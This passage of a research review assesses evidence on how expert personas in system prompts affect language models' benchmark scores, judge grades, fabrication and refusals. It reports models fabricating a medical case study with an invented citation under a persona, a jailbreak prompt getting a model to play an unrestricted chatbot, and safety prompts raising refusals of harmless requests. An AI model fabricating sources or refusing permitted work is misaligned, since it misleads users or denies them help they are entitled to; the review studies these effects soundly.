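For Qwen2.5-7B, the table contains no evidence that a real expert persona harms recall. All of its loss, 4.6 and 5.7 points, comes from the two areas where its persona was a helpful assistant, which is close to its default prompt. An empty system prompt lowered its score by less than a point in either area, so losing the default doesn't explain the drop. The longer versions of the helpful persona may explain it, because they call for thorough responses. The middle-length one also calls for examples and step-by-step explanations. These instructions are poorly suited to questions that need a one-letter answer.

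The exact ties in STEM and the humanities are a little suspicious, however. Almost any change to a prompt flips some answers, and even emptying the system prompt moved Qwen's scores in these areas by 0.5 and 0.3 points. For both areas to tie to the nearest tenth, the persona must have corrected as many answers as it made wrong, to within a few questions out of several thousand. That could be luck, or the persona may never have reached the model in those runs. Hu and colleagues also write in their text that an expert persona did worse in all four areas and scored 68.0 overall, which cannot be the same set of results as the 69.0 in the table.

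Llama-3.1-8B had the largest losses, and the biggest of them is hard to explain as lost knowledge. Its social-science score fell from 77.3 to 21.8 per cent, for which the formula for K gives −4 per cent. A model that had forgotten everything would guess, and on about 3,000 four-option questions it would score between about 23.5 and 26.5 per cent 95 per cent of the time. Something other than ignorance must push a score further below chance than that. For example, a model that always picks the same letter will score below 25 per cent if that letter is the right answer slightly less than a quarter of the time. Counting the letters Llama chose would show whether it did this.

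With the helpful-assistant persona, Llama lost 55.5 points in the social sciences but only 6.2 in the "other" subjects, which include medicine and business. It is hard to see how worse recall could do so much damage in economics and psychology and leave medicine nearly intact. A fault in one batch of runs could explain the difference. The social sciences result alone accounts for more than half of Llama's overall loss of about 22 points.

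Llama also lost 13.8 points in STEM and 14.5 in the humanities, where the personas did match, and its scores there stayed well above chance. Part of the loss comes from replacing the default prompt, because an empty prompt lowers the scores by 4.1 and 6.6 points. The remaining 8 to 10 points are the best evidence in the table that an expert persona itself does harm.

That something is probably not recall. By the guessing formula, the share of STEM answers Llama could recall would have fallen from 45 per cent to 27 per cent, a loss of two-fifths. Yet the LLM judge gave its written STEM answers higher grades with the matched persona. The judge can miss errors, and ten questions are a small sample, but a model that had lost that much knowledge would be unlikely to write better answers.

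Mistral-7B lost only 1.4 points, which fits both the expression reading and Hu and colleagues' account, so it doesn't help decide between them. An earlier version of the model was among those whose letters nearly always agreed with their text, so under the expression reading a persona had less to disturb. Hu and colleagues say Mistral is less sensitive to personas because its developer gave it no default system prompt.

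Mistral's written answers are a problem for the expression reading. Hu and colleagues quote its replies to a question about the probability that two dice total at least 3. Without a persona, it correctly answered 35/36, explaining that only a double one falls short. With a mathematician persona, it wrote that "3 + 6 = 9 outcomes" give a total below 3, and the judge's grade dropped from 9 to 1.5. Neither answer involved letter probabilities, so a persona can evidently accompany a worse answer in prose too. However, this is a single example chosen to make the point, and the error was in counting, not recall. The size of Mistral's average drop on MT-Bench is also questionable, because its no-persona grade of 8.74 is more than a point above that of Qwen2.5-7B, which beats it by 12 points on MMLU.

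The two reasoning-distilled models give mixed evidence on whether unsuitable scoring caused the losses. DeepSeek trained both to write out long reasoning before answering, so scoring the first token suits neither. If unsuitable scoring were enough to cause the damage, both should have lost heavily. DeepSeek's Qwen lost 18 points and came close to chance in the "other" subjects, but DeepSeek's Llama lost less than 3 points.

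Small errors in the matched rows, which the argument depends on, are another reason for caution. In the no-persona row, weighting the four areas by their number of questions reproduces every model's overall score. In the matched rows, the same calculation gives 69.4 for Qwen2.5-7B where the table has 69.0, 46.9 for Llama where it has 46.3, and 33.5 for DeepSeek's Qwen where it has 34.4.

The table shows that letter scores in some models are very sensitive to the text before the question, including text that contains no claim of expertise. The claim that expert personas damage knowledge is therefore too strong for this evidence.

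### Extra text, and acting ignorant

A persona also lengthens the prompt, and added length alone can disturb a model. Hu and colleagues suggest that length explains the gains of the reasoning-distilled models, though they had no neutral text of equal length for comparison. But length is a poor explanation for the MMLU losses. The five worked examples already make the prompt long, and the first five or so tokens of persona lowered scores twice as much as the next 145. Qwen2.5-7B's STEM scores are also hard to explain by length. The twelve personas come in the same lengths, but the matched one did not lower the scores, while the other eleven lowered them by about 11 points each on average.

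That gap between matched and unmatched personas suggests instead that the model may be pretending not to know the answer. A professional writer might well get a question on electromagnetism wrong, and a model that plays the part faithfully will too. Llama shows the same pattern in STEM, scoring 45.1 per cent with the matched persona and about 36 per cent with the other eleven.

Acting ignorant is a good explanation for the harm done by an unsuitable persona, but it cannot be the main cause of the losses in the matched rows. A scientist has no reason to feign ignorance of science, and a helpful assistant has no reason to feign ignorance of anything. In STEM, Mistral and the two DeepSeek models scored almost the same with matched personas as with average ones.

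### Evidence from inside the models

Researchers need more than scores to find where in a model the damage happens. They can examine and alter the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes as it processes the text. Two studies did this for personas, though neither used expert personas like those in Hu and colleagues' prompts.

In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain (2025) tested three small models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on MMLU. The personas were students described as good, sharp, bad or dumb, or by their race or colour. The system prompts differed by only one token, so prompt length could not have affected the results.

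Activation patching then works like this:

1. Find a question that the model answers correctly under one persona and wrongly under another.
2. Run the model with the first persona and save its activations.
3. Run it with the second persona, but overwrite the output of one layer with the saved version.
4. See whether the correct letter recovers.

If it does, that layer carries some of the difference between the personas. Poonia and Jain measured the recovery as the rise in the correct letter's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) minus the average rise over all four letters. The subtraction is needed for the same reason as the two-factor formula above. A patch that raises all four logits equally makes the model more likely to answer with a letter, but no better at choosing the correct one.

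In the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the earliest feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, had a large effect. So did the middle attention layers, which move information between tokens. Patching the first feed-forward layer only at the persona word worked almost as well as patching it at every position. Poonia and Jain conclude that the early layers turn the word into a richer representation of the persona, and that the middle layers carry this representation to where the model chooses its answer.

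This is causal evidence that a persona can change which letter a model chooses. It doesn't show whether the model failed to retrieve the fact or retrieved it and chose another letter, because either would change the letter's logit. The average effect was also tiny, with the probability of the correct answer only 0.27 percentage points lower for students described negatively than for those described positively. The patching results come from the unusual questions on which one word changed the answer. If one word has so little effect on average, the double-digit losses in Hu and colleagues' Llama runs probably have some cause other than the model matching its answers to the persona's implied ability.

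Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, tested knowledge more directly. He told models from four families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo) that they were a European scholar living in 1500, and asked whether various statements were true. With the persona, the models affirmed 41 to 89 per cent of the falsehoods that people believed in 1500, compared with 3 to 6 per cent without it.

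Ghosh also applied truth probes, the kind of classifier that Sturgeon and colleagues used, to the models' internal representations. A linear truth probe finds a direction in activation space that separates true statements from false ones. When the models played the scholar, their representations of the period's false beliefs shifted along this direction towards "true". So far, this looks like a change in what the models represent as fact.

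He then removed the truth directions from the activations and asked again. This undid only 0 to 13 per cent of the persona's effect. It should have undone most of the effect if the persona worked by relabelling falsehoods as true and the model used those labels to answer. In a hypothetical case where the persona raised false affirmations from 5 to 65 per cent, removal would leave them at 57 per cent or higher. A probe placed where the model produces its answer tracked the answer closely, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.94, but the direction it found accounted for only 1 to 18 per cent of the effect. The results were similar when the models wrote full sentences.

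Ghosh is fairly confident of the effect but less confident of the mechanism. He tested only linear probes, and a model could store truth in a way that a single direction doesn't capture. Removing that direction would then miss it.

His finding that the probes follow the persona seems to contradict Sturgeon and colleagues, who found that role-play hardly moved the representation of truth. This may be partly because they count different things as movement. Sturgeon and colleagues also found that prompting a model to play a historical character raised the truth scores of falsehoods the character would believe, relative to matched falsehoods he would reject, for all 15 characters. They call role-play shallow because, in models they fine-tuned to play a character, the falsehoods he would believe still scored nearer to false than to true. When they challenged the fine-tuned models with "Are you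 sure? Many experts disagree", the models maintained only 14 per cent of the false beliefs. In an example from their summary of the work, the model playing Darwin first answers that the aether carries light, then backs down and answers that the question is beyond his competence.

The two studies agree that the false answer does not seem to depend on a shift in the truth representation, whether or not one occurs. A persona can therefore make a model give many wrong answers without the model losing the right ones, so a lower score does not prove that knowledge was lost.

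How far this extends to expert personas is uncertain, for the same reasons as with Sturgeon and colleagues' results. Unlike a physicist, a scholar in 1500 is supposed to be wrong about the planets. An expert persona might also interfere with retrieving a fact, which judging finished statements would not reveal.

### The experiment that would decide

None of the persona studies discussed so far scored the same model on the same questions with both scoring methods. Wang and colleagues compared the methods without personas, and Hu and colleagues compared personas using only one method. Testing a model with and without personas, and scoring its answers both ways, would largely show whether lower MMLU scores mean lost knowledge.

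The experiment would use Hu and colleagues' models, personas and MMLU questions, adding an economist and a doctor so that every area has a real expert. Each question would appear with the default system prompt, an empty one, the matched persona, an unmatched persona and a neutral passage of the same length, perhaps a description of a railway station. Sturgeon and colleagues used a similar control, replacing facts about a character with neutral facts of equal length, and it did not reproduce the persona's effect on their probes. Kassis used a general guide to scientific rigour as a similar control for long profiles.

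The researchers would score every condition by letter probability, by a single written letter and by a letter at the end of a written explanation. The middle method is needed because a model that explains first might reason its way back to a fact it had failed to recall, which would hide real damage. The possible causes predict different results:

| Cause | Letter probability | Single written letter | Explanation, then letter |
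|---|---|---|---|
| Impaired recall | Falls with the persona | Falls about as much | Falls, or partly recovers |
| Changed expression | Falls with the persona | Little change | Little change |
| Extra text | Falls as much with the neutral passage | Same | Same |
| Acting ignorant | Falls mainly with unmatched personas | Same | Same, perhaps with refusals |

A mixture is likely, and subtraction can divide it up. Let L be the score by letter probability and W the score by written letter, each with the neutral passage (n) or the persona (p). Then

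Loss due to scoring = (Lₙ − Lₚ) − (Wₙ − Wₚ)

Suppose L falls from 65 to 50 and W falls from 66 to 63. The scoring accounts for 12 points of L's 15-point drop, and the other 3 are a loss that users would notice.

A few more checks would make the result easier to interpret. Recording the total probability of the four answer letters would show whether the persona had made the model more likely to open with a sentence. Shuffling the options would expose a model that chose the same letter whatever the options said. Repeating the letter scoring after a prefilled "The correct option is:" would test whether the fix for mismatch also removes the persona's effect. Refusals need a separate count because they don't show that the model lacks the knowledge.

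The experiment would take little compute. Hu and colleagues ran all of theirs on machines with a single GPU. If a persona changed whether one answer in ten was right, the standard error of the difference across 14,042 questions would be about 0.3 points, small enough to detect a loss of 1 point. Repeating the experiment on current models would be harder. Many commercial models now reason before they answer, and their first-token probabilities aren't available, so researchers could run the full comparison only on open models. They could score closed models only on their written answers, which are also all that users see.

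## Whether the gains in safety and preference are real improvements

The other half of the task-type hypothesis is that expert personas help with writing, role-play, format and refusal. Hu and colleagues support it with higher grades from an LLM judge on MT-Bench and more refusals of harmful requests. The higher grades are an improvement only if readers would also find the answers better, and the extra refusals only if the model doesn't start refusing harmless requests too.

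### Ten questions per category

The table shows how matched personas changed each model's MT-Bench grades. An asterisk marks a change more than twice its standard error, which is roughly the usual threshold for statistical significance.

| Category | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | DeepSeek's Llama | DeepSeek's Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.60 | −0.25 | −1.35* |
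| Role-play | +0.10 | +1.08* | −1.55* | +0.05 | −0.20 |
| Reasoning | +0.40 | +0.50 | −1.55* | +1.00 | +0.95 |
| Mathematics | −0.15 | −0.17 | −2.95* | +0.05 | −0.70 |
| Coding | −0.65 | −1.15 | −1.65* | +0.60 | +1.45 |
| Extraction | +0.20 | +1.65* | −2.73* | −0.81 | −0.10 |
| STEM | +0.60 | +0.47* | −0.95* | +0.40 | +0.07 |
| Humanities | −0.85 | −0.33 | −0.65 | +0.70 | −0.47 |
| Average grade | 7.56 → 7.53 | 7.23 → 7.46 | 8.74 → 7.16 | 6.51 → 6.73 | 6.78 → 6.73 |

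Hu and colleagues cite Qwen2.5-7B's gain in reasoning, from 7.30 to 7.70, as evidence that personas help. The two grades have standard errors of 0.46 and 0.49, so the standard error of the difference is

√(0.46² + 0.49²) = 0.67

and the 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.9 to +1.7. The persona could have helped a lot, done nothing or done harm. Each category has only 20 grades, two per question, so a gain of 0.40 amounts to 8 points in total. A single answer going from 1 to 9 would produce all of it.

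This calculation treats the grades with and without the persona as independent. Both conditions used the same ten questions, so the true error may be smaller, but a gain of 0.40 would be significant only if the two sets of grades correlated above 0.9. If the error is as large as calculated, a test would need about 110 questions per category to detect a gain of this size. None of Qwen's other gains is significant either.

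Across the five models, 18 grades rose and 22 fell. Ten of these changes pass the threshold, and chance alone would produce about two, so personas do affect the grades. But seven of the ten are losses. Writing got worse in four of the five models, even though it should be among the tasks that benefit most.

Mistral-7B scored lower with a persona in every category, and its drop in role-play was more than three times the standard error. Its average of 8.74 without a persona looked suspiciously high, but a fine-tuned version averaged 8.90, also without a persona. These results don't fit Hu and colleagues' statement that personas consistently help with alignment-dependent tasks.

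Llama-3.1-8B provides the best evidence of a real gain. Its grade for extraction (pulling information out of a text) rose from 5.55 to 7.20, and its role-play and STEM grades rose significantly. However, only the STEM gain depended on having the right expert. The average of all twelve personas produced about two-thirds of the extraction gain and nearly 90 per cent of the role-play gain.

Some of the results for Qwen2.5-7B differ between Hu and colleagues' text and their table. The gain in extraction is 0.65 in the text and 0.20 in the table. The loss in the humanities is 0.20 in the text and 0.85 in the table, and the loss in mathematics is 0.10 in the text and 0.15 in the table. The figures in the text are for the longest personas, which may explain the difference. Even the larger gain in extraction would be only slightly more than one standard error.

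### What an LLM judge rewards

Even a statistically solid gain could come from the judge's preference for answers that look thorough. Signs of depth, such as headings and numbered steps, are easy to see, but to check accuracy the judge has to work out the answer itself, which it may not be able to do.

When Mistral-7B judged its own answers, it rated those written with a mathematician persona higher in 68 of 100 comparisons, even though the persona lowered its MT-Bench mathematics grade by 2.95 points. Hu and colleagues concluded that the model was rewarding long, step-by-step answers even when they were wrong. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because Mistral wrote the 100 questions itself and they weren't from MT-Bench. Qwen3-32B detected the errors in the MT-Bench answers even though it also graded answers one at a time, so the judge's ability matters as well as the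 grading method.

Recent tests suggest that only some judges favour length. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five models 50 pairs of answers in which one was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long and no better. He measured bias as

Bias = share of pairs where the judge prefers the longer answer − share where it prefers the shorter one

An unbiased judge would score zero. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answers, at −0.12. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found less bias, with all 21 judges scoring below 0.011 on MT-Bench, but warns that results could differ with other judge instructions or tasks.

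In Xu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 preferred the expert answers by 48.5 per cent to 23, which is +0.26 on Soumik's scale. Three of Soumik's five judges had a length bias about that large or larger. But the expert answers in Xu and colleagues' experiment were only 28 per cent longer, so length may explain just part of the preference.

Layout had a larger effect than length. When two answers had the same content but only one used markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, four of Soumik's judges favoured the markdown version by 0.40 to 0.76. Two people who rated 30 of the pairs chose markdown 57 per cent of the time on average, while those four judges chose it 73 to 97 per cent of the time. Soumik didn't test any Qwen models, so we don't know how large this bias is in Hu and colleagues' judge.

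The judge's bias towards lists matters because expert personas change layout. In Hu and colleagues' example of an email to a supervisor, the model with the writer persona adds a subject line and a numbered list of points to comment on, and the grade rises from 7 to 9. A supervisor might well prefer that version too, but we can't tell from the grade how much of the rise comes from that bias rather than from greater usefulness. Hu and colleagues say the STEM gain occurs because the persona moves the answer towards a structure the judge expects, without adding facts.

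### Expert depth in real requests

Ji and colleagues have better evidence on open-ended answers, because they measured several qualities separately and checked their judge against human judgments. They searched two collections of real conversations, ShareGPT90K and WildChat, for requests in which the user assigned the model a role along with a task. They wrote two versions of each request, one with the role and one without, and added the same one to three constraints to both. Each version became a conversation of up to five turns, with Qwen3.5-397B playing the user. This gave about 1,340 pairs of conversations for each of eight models.

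For each quality, an LLM wrote a checklist of three to seven yes-or-no questions about the task without seeing the role, and a judge applied it to both answers. Scores run from 1 (no items passed) to 5 (all items passed), so a one-point gain means passing another quarter of the checklist. "Expert depth" covers points such as trade-offs and edge cases. "Procedural fidelity" measures whether a plan, table or program is complete enough to use. "Non-fabrication" measures whether the answer avoids specific claims, such as statistics and citations, that nothing in the conversation supports.

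| Model | Expert depth | Procedural fidelity | Non-fabrication | Met all constraints, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | +0.99 | +0.69 | −0.12 | 76.9 → 52.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +0.92 | +0.63 | −0.08 | 80.3 → 53.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | +0.98 | +0.63 | 0.00 | 80.3 → 53.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +0.96 | +0.80 | −0.03 | 84.5 → 55.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.39 | +0.51 | +0.05 | 78.4 → 58.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.01 | −0.24 | −0.05 | 74.9 → 58.0 |
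| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.53 | +0.19 | −0.08 | 89.4 → 60.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.05 | +0.19 | −0.04 | 89.0 → 58.9 |

Expert depth rose clearly in six of the eight models. Llama 3.3's small rise could be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained no depth, and its answers became less complete and, according to the judge, less accurate.

Every model followed constraints less often with a persona, and those that had followed them best tended to drop the most. Scores ranged from 75 to 89 per cent without a persona and from 52 to 60 per cent with one. That such different models ended up with similar scores suggests that assigning a role, or something else about the paired prompts, makes some constraints hard for almost any model.

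### How far the gain in depth holds up

Answers with a persona were longer, and a longer answer can cover more of the trade-offs and edge cases on a checklist. Ji and colleagues controlled for length in two ways in the four Qwen models, where it increased most. First, they kept only the pairs in which the persona's answer was between 0.8 and 1.2 times as long as the other. Then they used all the pairs and estimated the persona's effect while holding the difference in length constant.

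| Quality | All pairs | Pairs of similar length | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert depth | +0.97 | +0.46 | +0.36 |
| Procedural fidelity | +0.69 | +0.23 | +0.21 |
| Non-fabrication | −0.06 | +0.05 | −0.01 |

So length accounts for roughly half to two-thirds of these models' gain in depth. Ji and colleagues count the added length as part of the persona's effect, because the persona makes the answers longer. That fairly describes what happens when a user adds a role. But the user might get the same depth by asking for a detailed answer that covers exceptions, which Ji and colleagues did not test. They also did not test random personas, so it is unclear how much the choice of expert mattered.

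Ji and colleagues had three other judges rescore 200 pairs of answers from Qwen3.5-397B, because that model was both the main judge and one of the models tested. The table shows the persona's effect according to each judge.

| Quality | Qwen3.5-397B | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert depth | +0.35 | +0.37 | +0.28 | +0.05 |
| Procedural fidelity | +0.49 | +0.63 | +0.60 | +0.52 |
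| Domain correctness | +0.08 | +0.02 | −0.07 | −0.15 |
| Consistency between turns | +0.11 | +0.12 | −0.45 | −0.40 |
| Non-fabrication | −0.02 | −0.05 | −0.16 | −0.20 |

All four judges scored the answers as more complete with the persona, so this gain doesn't come from a Qwen model favouring its own output. Claude Opus 4.8's scores showed almost no gain in depth. The judges' scores also conflicted on whether the persona made answers more correct, which is likely to matter most to a user consulting an "expert". The original judge's estimate for depth was much lower on these 200 pairs (+0.35) than on the full set (+0.96), so the comparison shows the direction of the effects more reliably than their size.

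Three people also marked 100 pairs with the same checklists, without being told which answer was written with the persona. Ji and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge's kappa with the three people was 0.69, 0.60 and 0.70, compared with 0.62 among the people. Agreement was high on expert depth and procedural fidelity, moderate on non-fabrication and poor on whether the tone suited the task.

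This is good evidence that the judge applied the checklists much as a person would. It doesn't show that people prefer higher-scoring answers, because the annotators marked checklist items and didn't choose the answer they would rather receive. A reader may also find a deeper answer harder to use, and Xiao and colleagues' expert prompt raised grades for depth but lowered them for clarity.

### Unsupported details

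A persona also gives a model more opportunities to make things up. The average changes in non-fabrication are small, and in the Qwen models they disappear after the adjustment for length. But when Ji and colleagues had a judge directly compare answers with and without the persona for six models, the judge preferred the persona's answer on non-fabrication only 22 to 36 per cent of the time, compared with 66 to 76 per cent on expert depth. This is probably because a longer, more specific answer includes more claims that could lack support.

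Ji and colleagues sorted by type 321 unsupported answers that Qwen3.5-397B gave with a persona, which were 7.3 per cent of its responses. About a third involved statistics and a quarter involved named people, organisations or similar entities. Others included studies and web addresses. The judge didn't look anything up, so some of these details may be true.

In one extreme case, a user asked for a medical case study of a named woman, with references to images. Without a persona, the model refused, partly because the images didn't exist. With the persona "Medical Researcher", it wrote a detailed study with scan results, a journal citation and the signature of a chief of rehabilitation, none of which the user had supplied. Its scores for expert depth and procedural fidelity rose from 1 to 5, while its score for non-fabrication fell from 5 to 2.6. A judge that gave a single grade for helpfulness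 could easily count this as a large improvement.

### The format a user asks for

Hu and colleagues report that an expert persona consistently improves format following, while Ji and colleagues found that it reduces obedience to constraints, but the two studies measured different things. Hu and colleagues inferred better formatting from a judge's grades, and nobody had asked for the subject line and numbered list in their email example. Ji and colleagues told the models what format to use and checked whether they used it.

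A persona seems to make an answer look more like a professional's work, which helps when the user has left the format open and can hurt when the user has specified one. In another of Ji and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a regular expression, a pattern for searching text, that finds mentions of a thirteenth month's salary in German, and says the reply must not contain any commas. Without a persona, the model returns only the expression and passes. With an analyst persona, it introduces the expression, explains it and notes that it contains no commas, as instructed, but the explanation contains four commas.

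Fictional personas cause similar losses. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, had seven models play characters such as HAL 9000 and tested them on IFBench, which sets constraints that a program can check. In most rounds of long conversations, the models were less accurate in character than without a persona. Expert personas may not interfere less than fictional ones, since the losses in Ji and colleagues' study were large even for ordinary roles such as analyst.

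If a company's software has to read a model's output, higher layout ratings from the judge would do little to make up for replies that ignore the required layout.

### More refusals of harmful requests

The safety results look stronger. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests each model refused without a persona and with the safety monitor persona.

| Model | HarmBench | JailbreakBench | PKU-SafeRLHF |
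|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.0 → 66.8 | 55.7 → 69.6 | 63.2 → 65.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.5 → 79.0 | 19.0 → 29.1 | 73.2 → 77.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 94.5 → 96.0 | 68.4 → 68.4 | 93.6 → 97.8 |
| DeepSeek's Llama | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.4 |
| DeepSeek's Qwen | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |

Hu and colleagues' best-known gain, 17.7 points on JailbreakBench, amounts to 14 more refusals, but their table shows a gain of only 11 for the same model. Treating the two conditions as separate samples gives a 95 per cent interval of about 3 to 33 points for a gain of 14 refusals and −1 to 29 points for a gain of 11. Both conditions used the same requests, so a paired analysis could give a narrower interval, but it would need the results for each request.

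Llama's gain on HarmBench is more convincing. The safety persona increased the number of its responses classed as refusals by 50 out of 400, or 12.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6 points.

The model under test usually classified its own responses as refusals or not. Spotting a refusal is simpler than grading mathematics, but models of this size had already proved unreliable at judging their own work. A persona that makes refusals more explicit could also make them easier for a weak judge to spot. An independent judge, or a person checking a sample, would show whether refusals actually increased.

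Hu and colleagues also stopped every response after 256 tokens, roughly 200 words. This could affect the DeepSeek models in particular, since they write out their reasoning first and may often have reached the limit before answering. The models' near-zero refusal rates may therefore reflect the cut-off as well as the loss of safety training, which Hu and colleagues propose as the explanation.

A refusal also doesn't necessarily prevent harm. In Hu and colleagues' example from JailbreakBench, the request tells Qwen2.5-7B to play a chatbot with no restrictions. Without the persona, the model plays along and threatens the user theatrically but provides no dangerous information. With the persona, it refuses. The refusal is the better response and counts as a success, but it is weak evidence that the persona would stop the model from giving instructions for a weapon.

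### Refusals of harmless requests

Hu and colleagues tested only harmful requests, so over-refusal under their safety persona is unknown. A model can refuse more harmful requests because it has become better at recognising them or because it has become more willing to refuse anything that sounds dangerous. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates the two. If H is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and F is the share of harmless ones, then

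d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. A higher d′ means the model's refusals better separate harmful from harmless requests, and a lower c means the model refuses more readily.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied this method to 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. They wrote 72 system prompts with eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. The prompts affected the models' willingness to refuse much more than their ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. In all 13 models, c was lower with prompts that put refusal first than with prompts that put answering first, and the average fell from 0.553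 to 0.302. At the models' average d′ of about 2.37, that shift would raise refusals of harmful requests from 74 to 81 per cent and refusals of harmless ones from 4 to 7 per cent.

Clearer instructions also made models more willing to refuse, but not reliably better at telling which requests to refuse. Average d′, which measures that ability, was 2.36 with vague prompts, 2.35 with explicit ones and 2.41 with prompts that also said what to do in uncertain cases. The results for the newest models are less certain, because Gupta and Tanwisuth tested the three commercial ones on only 28 to 30 requests each. They used Llama-3.1-8B to judge the responses, and a human rater agreed with only 69 per cent of a sample of the final labels. However, the labels covered six kinds of response, and most of the disagreements were about partial help.

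In *PsychoSafe*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) wrote a long system prompt that tells a model to refuse sensitive requests supportively, with advice from crisis counselling and details of helplines. They tested it with Qwen3.5-27B on XSTest, which has 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python script, and 200 harmful ones with similar wording.

| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ | c |
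|---|---|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | 59.0% | 13.2% | 1.34 | 0.44 |
| Supportive refusal prompt | 78.5% | 24.0% | 1.50 | −0.04 |

On the harmful requests alone, the gain is 19.5 points, larger than Hu and colleagues' 17.7. But the last two columns, calculated from the formulas, show that c fell by almost half a point while d′ rose by only 0.15, less than its standard error of about 0.19. The model became more cautious, and the data don't show that it got better at recognising harm.

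The value of that trade depends on the mix of requests. Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests that sound dangerous and 100 of them are harmful. At these rates, the prompt would make the model refuse about 20 more harmful requests and 97 more harmless ones. That might suit a crisis service for teenagers but would be a nuisance in an assistant for programmers.

Other recent tests also found more over-refusal. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) reports that system prompts that emphasise safety increased it on three sets of harmless requests. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), a safety prompt raised complete refusals of harmless but sensitive requests from 2.3 to 13.3 per cent for GPT-5.2 and from 4.7 to 11.7 per cent for gpt-oss-20b, though the effect varied between models. The same problem appeared earlier in *XSTest* (2023), where an early Mistral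 model fully refused 2 of the 250 harmless requests with no system prompt and 24 with a safety prompt.

The drawback isn't always large, and it was tiny with Anthropic's production prompt for Claude Fable 5.1. But it is common enough that testing only harmful requests can't establish that a persona has improved a model's safety behaviour overall.

### Expertise or an instruction to refuse

If a safety persona works by bringing out expertise, the model should get better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones, which would raise d′. If it works as an instruction, the model should mainly become more likely to refuse in general. Hu and colleagues' data can't show which explanation is right, because they include no harmless requests and d′ can't be calculated without them. The other studies support the second explanation, since they changed refusal rates with instructions that claimed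 no expertise, such as Gupta and Tanwisuth's prompt "Be safety-first when responding."

Hu and colleagues' test of three persona lengths gives a little more evidence. "You are a safety monitor" raised Qwen2.5-7B's refusals on JailbreakBench by 8.9 points, half as much as the longest version, which adds text describing how to do the job. But the job title is itself close to an instruction, because a safety monitor's work is largely to spot and stop harm.

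The persona text also includes instructions to avoid refusing harmless requests and to judge by principle instead of by keywords. These might limit over-refusal, but such instructions don't always work. Barmina and colleagues' prompt included an instruction to treat educational questions as ordinary ones, and refusals of harmless requests still nearly doubled. Some of Gupta and Tanwisuth's most detailed prompts included warnings against over-refusal, yet the most detailed prompts as a group made models the most willing to refuse.

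Personas unrelated to safety can make a model refuse more or less often. With the "Medical Researcher" persona, the model complied with a request it otherwise refused, while Basil and colleagues' mismatched experts made Gemini 2.5 Flash decline harmless exam questions. In *Persistent Personas?*, models playing fictional characters were at first more likely both to answer harmful requests and to refuse harmless ones, so they were worse at telling the two apart. Refusals of harmful requests returned towards the normal level as the conversations went on.

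The effect may be smaller in more capable models. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, gave 16 models personas defined by gender, race, religion or disability, and found that the personas affected false refusals less in more capable models. The choice of model and task mattered more than the persona. None of these studies included the equivalent test for a safety expert, which would compare the full persona with the same instructions without the job title, on both harmful and harmless requests.

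## Whether task type is the right dividing line

The task-type hypothesis assumes that a model's knowledge comes from pretraining and its manner from later training. It also assumes that researchers can tell which of the two a task depends on without looking at how a persona changed the score. The first assumption dates back to 2023, and later work partly supports it. The evidence for the second is weaker. The division of tasks fits the model whose results suggested it much better than it fits most of the other models, and a persona can both help and hurt within a single task.

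### Where knowledge and manner come from

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) called the premise the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use when responding to users. If so, later training should need only a few examples. Zhou and colleagues trained a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on just 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers. People compared responses from this model and other systems to 300 new prompts, and judged the model's responses at least as good as GPT-4's 43 per cent of the time.

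Only 13 of the 1,000 examples showed the model refusing a harmful request. The model still responded safely to 80 per cent of 30 sensitive test prompts, though to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. A model can evidently learn a rough habit of refusing from very little data, which supports treating refusal as a matter of manner. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) also supports this view. It reports that changing only a model's output layer was enough for safety and for removing toxic language, but left a gap in school mathematics and on TruthfulQA.

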